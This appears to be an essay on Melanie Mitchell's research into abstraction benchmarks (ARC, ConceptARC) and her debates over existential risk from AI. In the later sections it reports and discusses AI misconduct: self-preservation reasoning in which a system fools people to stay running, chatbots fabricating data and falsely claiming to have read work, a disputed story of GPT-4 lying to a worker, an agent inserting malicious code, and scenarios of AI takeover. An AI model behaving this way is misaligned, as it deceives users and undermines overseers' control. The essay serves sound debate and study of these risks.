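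Mitchell had already questioned what such scores mean. A solver can get one puzzle about counting right without being able to count. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), she and Victor Odouard tested the program that had come second in the 2020 contest. It had solved a puzzle about picking the topmost stripe and another about moving objects to a boundary. They wrote new puzzles on the same two ideas, and the program solved 29% of those about top and bottom and 8% of those about boundaries.

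Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, extended this method to 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "copy" and "same and different". ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids for each puzzle, or 480 test grids in all. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, the solver keeps the lines that run in the same direction, and in a third, the solver compares the two halves of a grid. A trick that works on one of these puzzles is unlikely to work on all ten. The puzzles are also easier than Chollet's, so that a solver that can use a concept doesn't fail only because the puzzle is hard.

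With three guesses per grid, people got 91% right, the winner of the 2020 contest 52%, and GPT-4 25%. Many human errors were near misses. For example, one person copied an object to the right place but then deleted the original. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) raised GPT-4's score to 33% by giving it fuller instructions and a solved example. They also tested a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, because people had seen pictures while GPT-4 had read numbers standing for colours. On the 48 easiest grids, the image version scored 25% at best, compared with 69% for GPT-4 on text and 95% for people.

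### Right answers from the wrong rule

Two years later, the best model had caught up with people when it was given the grids as text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 grids. Mitchell co-authored the paper, and a revised version will appear at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Each model attempted each grid once as text and once as an image. On text, o3 scored 77%, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%, while people had got 73% right on their first attempt at the images. Claude would have scored about the same as people if the researchers had accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

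The researchers also asked each model to state its rule in words. They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples through a shortcut, and those that were wrong.

Claude used a shortcut on a puzzle about the middle colour. The models received each colour as a number, with blue as 1, red as 2, green as 3, yellow as 4 and grey as 5. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and, if there were several, to take the second smallest. On the rows above it works like this:

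- Blue, red, green is 1 2 3. Each number appears once and the second smallest is 2, so the answer is red, which is correct.
- Red, blue, green, blue, red is 2 1 3 1 2. Only 3 appears once, so the answer is green, which is also correct.
- Blue, yellow, grey is 1 4 5. The second smallest is 4, so the answer is yellow, correct again.
- Yellow, blue, grey is 4 1 5. The second smallest is still 4, so the answer is yellow, but the middle colour is now blue.

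Claude's rule happened to give the right answer in the study, as it does in the first three rows here. A benchmark that records only the answer would make it look as if Claude had the concept of a middle.

The researchers classified the rules from runs in which the models could also write and run Python code:

| Model | Right answers, text | Share of these without the intended rule | Right answers, images | Intended rule stated, images |
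|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

About 7% of people's right answers came with a shortcut or a wrong rule. Another 19% came with rules too vague to classify, and leaving those out raises the figure to 9%. If only right answers with the intended rule count, people score higher than o3, whose score on text drops from 76% to 55%, while people's drops from 73% to about 67%. The estimate for people assumes that their vague rules matched the intended ones as often as their clear rules did.

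With images, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three stated that rule more often than they produced the right grid, because they often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. O3's accuracy was 46 points lower on images than on text, but it stated the intended rule only about 17 points less often. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf compare the two kinds of error to a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Mitchell's group looked for both kinds in language models, though Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers nearly always look for the first.

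These results depend on whether the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases, but a model could produce a grid in some other way and then describe it. When the researchers ran some of the puzzles three times, a model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. So the results describe how often shortcuts turn up, but can't show that a model lacks a concept altogether.

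### Whether people take shortcuts too

People take shortcuts too, though apparently less often. Among the human rules that the researchers could classify, 4% fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. The comparison is not quite fair, because people saw colours, which have no natural order, so they couldn't have used Claude's shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people given rows of numbers might use it, and say that nobody has tested this. But they argue that others had used scores on the numerical version to claim humanlike abstraction, so shortcuts in that version undermine the claim whatever people would do. That is a good answer to the claims about ARC, but it leaves open how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

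In one puzzle, where the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping pile, Claude used a shortcut that did not rely on the numbers. It picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which works as long as the bottom shape has the most hidden. This rule would have given the right answer on all of that puzzle's test grids, so a perfect score would not have exposed it.

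Mitchell's group also ran a small test with a later model, GPT-5.2, in which they replaced the ten numbers with symbols such as ! and &. Its accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on Chollet's original puzzles, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. The group suspects that the model relied too heavily on the numbers because it had been trained on ARC puzzles. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process. Either way, the score depended on which symbols were used, a choice that was meant to be arbitrary.

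### Newer models

By 2026 the best models had nearly reached the top of the scale on Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation has followed them with ARC-AGI-2 and with ARC-AGI-3, which is interactive. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, went back to the original puzzles and asked whether a model that has found a rule can use it in other ways. This paper will also appear at NeurIPS 2026. For each puzzle, the model had to do five things:

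- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work back from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models with public weights, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. On 400 public puzzles, the models answered the usual question correctly 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models answered the usual question correctly 17% to 64% of the time and passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of the puzzles.

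Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver with an 84% chance on each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 42% of the time. It is more telling that a model could often write a precise rule and then fail to follow it. In cases where a model had written a program that solved all of the puzzle's own examples, it was also tested on the same puzzle in separate sessions, where it couldn't see that program. The five models together still got 16% of their invented examples wrong in those sessions, along with 10% of the backward problems and 7% of the judgements.

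Beger, Yi and Mitchell expect that a person who had really learned a rule could use it in all five ways, but they did not measure this. Team members confirmed that the new puzzles were solvable, but they checked this only in the usual format. People also make slips when they fill in large grids. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, which matters because Claude's score on all five tests fell from 38% to 22% with no allowance for thinking. More effort, or the stronger models released since, might narrow the gap. The models may have scored lower on the new puzzles because they had seen the public ones in training, as at least some models probably had, but the new puzzles were also harder.

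*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about what happens inside the models. Several of Mitchell's co-authors worked on the study, which used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles on the 16 ConceptARC concepts. The researchers tested only models whose weights are public, so the scores don't show what the leading companies' best systems can do. Each puzzle had ten test grids. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

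They then examined how the models represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving, removing or recolouring objects, tended to cluster together, even when their rules and layouts were very different. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models form stable abstractions of these operations. This is better evidence of abstraction than a high score, because unrelated tricks would not obviously produce such clusters. The models grouped puzzles much less by spatial ideas such as "inside and outside", which are among the concepts ConceptARC was built to test. This isn't necessarily a weakness, since people might also sort the puzzles by what they have to do to the objects.

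## Her case against existential risk from AI, and the replies

Mitchell was arguing against the idea that AI poses an existential risk before most people had heard of LLMs. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* and adapted a chapter of it as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He worried that people would give a very capable machine the wrong objective. In one of his examples, a superintelligent climate system must return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and its solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

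In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, an essay for the New York Times, Mitchell (2019) objected that it was odd for this machine to be wiser than any person and as fast and precise as a computer, yet lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted this. She thought the parts of intelligence couldn't be separated in this way, a point she made again in 2021 with the last of her four fallacies. She admitted "I can't prove it", but she expected a machine's objectives to develop along with its other qualities as it lived among people, and its common sense and social judgement to restrain it.

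She also borrowed a question from Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". He reasoned that neurons do complicated calculations, but nobody can load a grocery bill into their own neurons, and a thinking machine might be cut off from its circuits in the same way. This part of the essay is less convincing now, because an LLM can do fast arithmetic by writing and running a short program, without any access to its own circuits.

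Russell and Mitchell debated in February 2021 on the Munk Debates podcast. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion was that trying to build "true AI" is among the gravest existential risks facing people today. In the organisers' summary, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, one side held that superintelligent machines without an off switch were not far away, but that people could keep control if they acted now. The other side held that AI was nowhere close to human understanding and might never be.

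Her tone had sharpened by December 2022. In a Quanta Magazine essay that Mind Matters (2022) excerpted, she wrote that AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match people's, "looks something like a religion" to many outsiders.

### The Munk Debate

The live debate took place in a sold-out hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023 (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a call to pause AI development, argued for it. Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it.

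Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic outline of the recording, shows Mitchell going through three scenarios: a machine turns malevolent, a machine misreads its instructions, or people use AI to destroy humanity. Her case against them rests on four premises:

1. Superintelligence is not near.
2. A truly intelligent system would not misread its makers' goals so badly.
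3. The scenarios are speculation, without scientific evidence behind them.
4. Talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing.

In an interview with The Hub before the debate, she called misuse by bad actors "the only plausible" route to catastrophe, but she didn't believe in that route either. She doubted that AI would give people a new and incredibly powerful way to destroy humanity, and she thought society's institutions and technologies formed layers of protection against a sudden shock.

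LeCun was on the same side for different reasons. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and he thought making them safe was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, which nobody could have done in 1930 because the turbojet didn't exist yet. Engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and improve them step by step. They would give these systems no drive to dominate, which he thought came from evolution in some social species, not from intelligence. He also argued that if criminals had powerful AI, good people would have more powerful AI because they were more numerous and better funded.

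LeCun also told The Hub that LLMs "are intrinsically unsafe", and would still be unsafe if scaling them up somehow produced human-level intelligence. He was not worried, because he bet that they would disappear within five years and be replaced by something more controllable. Three and a half years later, LLMs are still the leading systems. His reassurance was about machines that nobody had built, so anyone who thinks that LLMs might reach human level can quote him to argue that AI is dangerous.

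Before the debate, 67% of the audience accepted the motion and 33% rejected it. Afterwards the figures were 64% and 36%, so Mitchell and LeCun won under the usual rule that the side that gains votes wins. But the organisers collected the second vote by email because the voting system had failed at the end of the evening. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, points out that nobody knows how many people replied, so the shift could be noise.

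### How near superintelligence is

In 2019 Mitchell wrote that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". She told The Hub that she couldn't say what AI would be like in 500 years. Her claim is therefore about the foreseeable future, but the motion had no date. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in a hundred years, most people would already call it an existential threat.

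Bengio said he didn't know when superhuman AI would come. He would worry even if it were 20 years away, because preparation is slow, as climate change has shown. To answer him, Mitchell has to be very confident that it is more than 20 years away, which is hard to justify. Her doubts about LLMs don't justify that confidence, because other researchers are working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and robots that learn from experience, and the neural networks behind today's systems were themselves an obscure part of AI thirty years before the debate.

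The other side's forecasts were also unreliable. Bengio had mentioned a 10% to 50% chance of superhuman AI, and later explained under von Wendt's post that the range came from a show of hands at a workshop. Tegmark told The Hub that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one, but it had not arrived by the end of 2025.

Even so, Mitchell's premise that superintelligence is "many decades, if not centuries" away is weaker than it was in 2023. She has said that AI's progress surprised her, and AI has since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. This doesn't show that superintelligence is close, but her estimate now needs more support than she has given it.

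### Knowing what people want and caring about it

In the debate, Mitchell called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but doesn't understand what they mean. The obvious reply is that such a machine would understand what people wanted and not care. A good con man, for example, understands his victims. One commenter on von Wendt's post wished Bengio and Tegmark had made this reply. On this reading, Russell's climate system knows that nobody wants to die, but that knowledge has no bearing on its goal.

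The general form of this idea is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any goal. The term "common sense" blurs the issue because it covers both knowing how things are, including what people value, and being moved by those values. Mitchell's argument supports the conclusion that an intelligent system would have this knowledge, but it needs a further step to show that the system would be moved by those values.

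Bengio told The Hub how a bad motive might arise. Developers can't write down exactly what they intend, so the system's goal always differs somewhat from their intention. Staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, since a switched-off system achieves nothing. Controlling its surroundings helps the system stay in operation, and those surroundings include people, whom it may need to please or fool.

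Mitchell answered in 2023 that AI systems "have no desires. They don't want anything." But Bengio's argument requires a system that pursues a goal over many steps, not one that has desires in the human sense, and a user can supply the goal. Researchers can then test how far a given system will go to protect its own operation.

Her better answer, from 2019, is that values and intelligence develop together, roughly as they do in people. But she also holds that LLMs learn in a way entirely unlike people. If so, we can't assume that they acquire human restraint along with their abilities. She could say that a system without that restraint isn't truly intelligent, but that would make her claim true by definition, and we would still have to ask what a very capable system that isn't "truly intelligent" might do.

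The orthogonality thesis also has limits. It is only the claim that a capable system with terrible goals is possible, and it doesn't cover how often training would produce one. LLMs learn from human writing and then from people who reward helpful answers. Someone can accept the thesis and still think that decent behaviour is fairly easy to train.

### Speculation and the burden of proof

Mitchell compared extinction scenarios to unfounded fears about vaccines, which can do great harm when people act on them and hold back something useful. She wanted any assessment of AI's dangers to rest on empirical data. She also told The Hub that it was "great marketing" for a company to say its AI could destroy humanity. This is a reason to distrust companies on the subject, but it doesn't answer Bengio's arguments.

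No data can exist on how often superintelligent machines destroy their makers. If a fleet of alien ships were approaching the Earth, nobody could put a well-tested number on the danger, but it would be foolish to call it negligible. Bengio made a similar point in the debate when he said that there is no evidence of a teapot orbiting among the planets, but plenty of evidence that AI systems keep getting more capable. Mitchell claimed that the risk was very low, not that it was zero, but this is also a forecast made without a tested model.

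Tegmark wanted to reverse the burden of proof. A drug company has to persuade regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it, and he thought AI companies should have to do the same. Mitchell's comparison with vaccines supports his argument, because fears about vaccines are unfounded largely thanks to trials that manufacturers had to run first.

### The survey behind the "10% chance"

In 2023, many people repeated the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. A column in Communications of the ACM reported that Mitchell checked the survey's website and found that only 162 people had answered that question, so "half" meant 81 people. The column compares this with 4,271 "respondents", but 4,271 is the number of people contacted, of whom 738 took part.

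Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Few people had skipped the question. Her team gave each version to a random fraction of the participants in order to ask more questions and compare wordings. A random sample of 162 is enough to estimate how the other participants would have answered to within about eight percentage points. In the same survey, 559 people answered a broader question, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. So the figure was sounder than Mitchell suggested, although the popular version left out part of the question, which was about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

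Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), repeated the exercise in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers:

| Outcome | Number who answered | Share giving it at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, through people's inability to control AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
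| Extremely bad long-run effects of human-level AI, such as extinction | 2,704 | 38% |

The median answers were 5% or 10%. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI might have been more likely to reply. However, participants who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell (a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell) objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

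It is less clear how reliable the numbers are. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, forecasters with strong records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Of those asked in 2023, 55% thought people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research, which is close to Mitchell's complaint.

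Still, 54% thought that Russell's problem, that an advanced AI gives "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", was very important or among the most important in the field. These opinions aren't the empirical evidence Mitchell asks for, but they make it hard to treat the worry as a fringe belief.

### Distraction from present harms

Mitchell accepts that AI does harm. She told The Hub that it could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of this was existential. In the debate she added that attention is limited, so focusing on extinction leaves less time for these problems.

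This premise depends on the others, because attention to extinction is wasted if the chance of it is negligible but hardly a distraction if the chance is 5%. Some work also serves both purposes. Better tools for seeing what goes on inside a model, for example, would help with biased decisions now and more dangerous behaviour later.

Researchers seem able to worry about both. When Grace and colleagues asked them which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 86% chose false information such as deepfakes, and 73% chose dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. But legislators have less time than survey respondents, so Mitchell's point is strongest as a claim about legislators. Establishing that claim would take evidence about what governments neglected, and she didn't present any in the debate.

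### Lying and scheming

Since 2023, Mitchell has objected as much to the language used about AI as to the forecasts. In her interview with The Hub, she disputed a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being a robot. She had looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even use the web, and that a person had suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in.

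By 2025 she was writing about AI misbehaviour that users were encountering themselves. Mitchell (2025) opens *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, a column for the journal Science, with a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website. Claude returned perfectly formatted results that it had made up. In another case, ChatGPT praised a writer's essays and, when she asked whether it had read them, falsely told her that it had read every word. Mitchell introduced the column in her newsletter as *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing*. That September she answered the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman's articles on AI in a post titled *Magical Thinking on AI*.

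In March 2026 she complained to Riley that many people were calling AI systems sentient, "devious" and "scheming", and that politicians believed them and were making policy on that basis. Such words are hard to avoid, as her own titles show. "Lie", for example, normally implies an intention to deceive, but there is no handy verb for making a false statement without that intention.

She develops the point about policy in The Yale Review. People who think of AI as a tool might regulate it like a medical device or a car. People who think of it as an agent that could go "rogue" will want more aggressive measures, such as limits on the computing power used in training. But the two views can lead to similar rules. Makers of medical devices often have to show that their products are safe before selling them, which is close to what Tegmark was asking for. A government could also limit computing power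 because it feared misuse, even if it didn't think the machine had a mind.

An AI agent with internet access could do worse than invent data. It could slip malicious code into a stranger's software project, even if the same model, asked separately, classifies such an attack as harmful.

This would be close to the gap between knowing and caring that Mitchell's critics describe. But it wouldn't show that the model had the lasting hidden aim that "scheming" usually suggests.

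Mitchell's caution about words helps us decide what such a case would prove, but it helps less in judging how dangerous the behaviour would be. We can describe malicious code without using words for mental states, and the project's owner would have the same problem whichever words we used.

### Danger without humanlike understanding

A machine can cause many kinds of harm without understanding the world as people do. A system that is very good at finding flaws in software can help a criminal, and one that invents data can mislead a doctor. It is harder to say whether an existential catastrophe could happen without that understanding.

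Mitchell can argue that a machine couldn't take control from people who are resisting, because it would have to cope with one unfamiliar situation after another, and AI does worst at this in her experiments. Unlike a failed proof, which does little harm, a failed attack may alert the victims. That would give society's layers of protection a chance to work, at least against an attacker that has to succeed several times in a row.

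This makes a takeover by a jagged system less likely, but how much less depends on how quickly its weaknesses shrink and how much people help it. Misuse weakens the argument further, since a human group could supply the judgement that the machine lacked. Tegmark also warned that AI speeds up research, so someone who wanted a new biological weapon might get in hours what would otherwise take a year. Mitchell replied in the debate that information about weapons was already online. But an expert can help someone use that information, and how well AI can do the same is a practical question that can't be settled from her general doubts about understanding.

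In Tegmark's remaining scenario, people gradually lose control of their future, without any attack or plan, because each step toward relying on AI seems beneficial. Companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that don't, and armies and governments face the same pressure. When The Hub asked Mitchell about a version of this scenario in 2023, she said she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life.

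Her worries in 2026 are closer to this than her position in the debate was. She told Riley that much of what Joseph Weizenbaum, who created Eliza, feared in the 1960s and 1970s had come true: people trust these systems more than they should, give up control to them "in very harmful ways" and hand over their own thinking. She also mentioned that AI's use in warfare had become a concern again. She doesn't call any of this existential. But if AI is as unreliable as she thinks, giving it control is riskier, and people can do that long before it matches human understanding.
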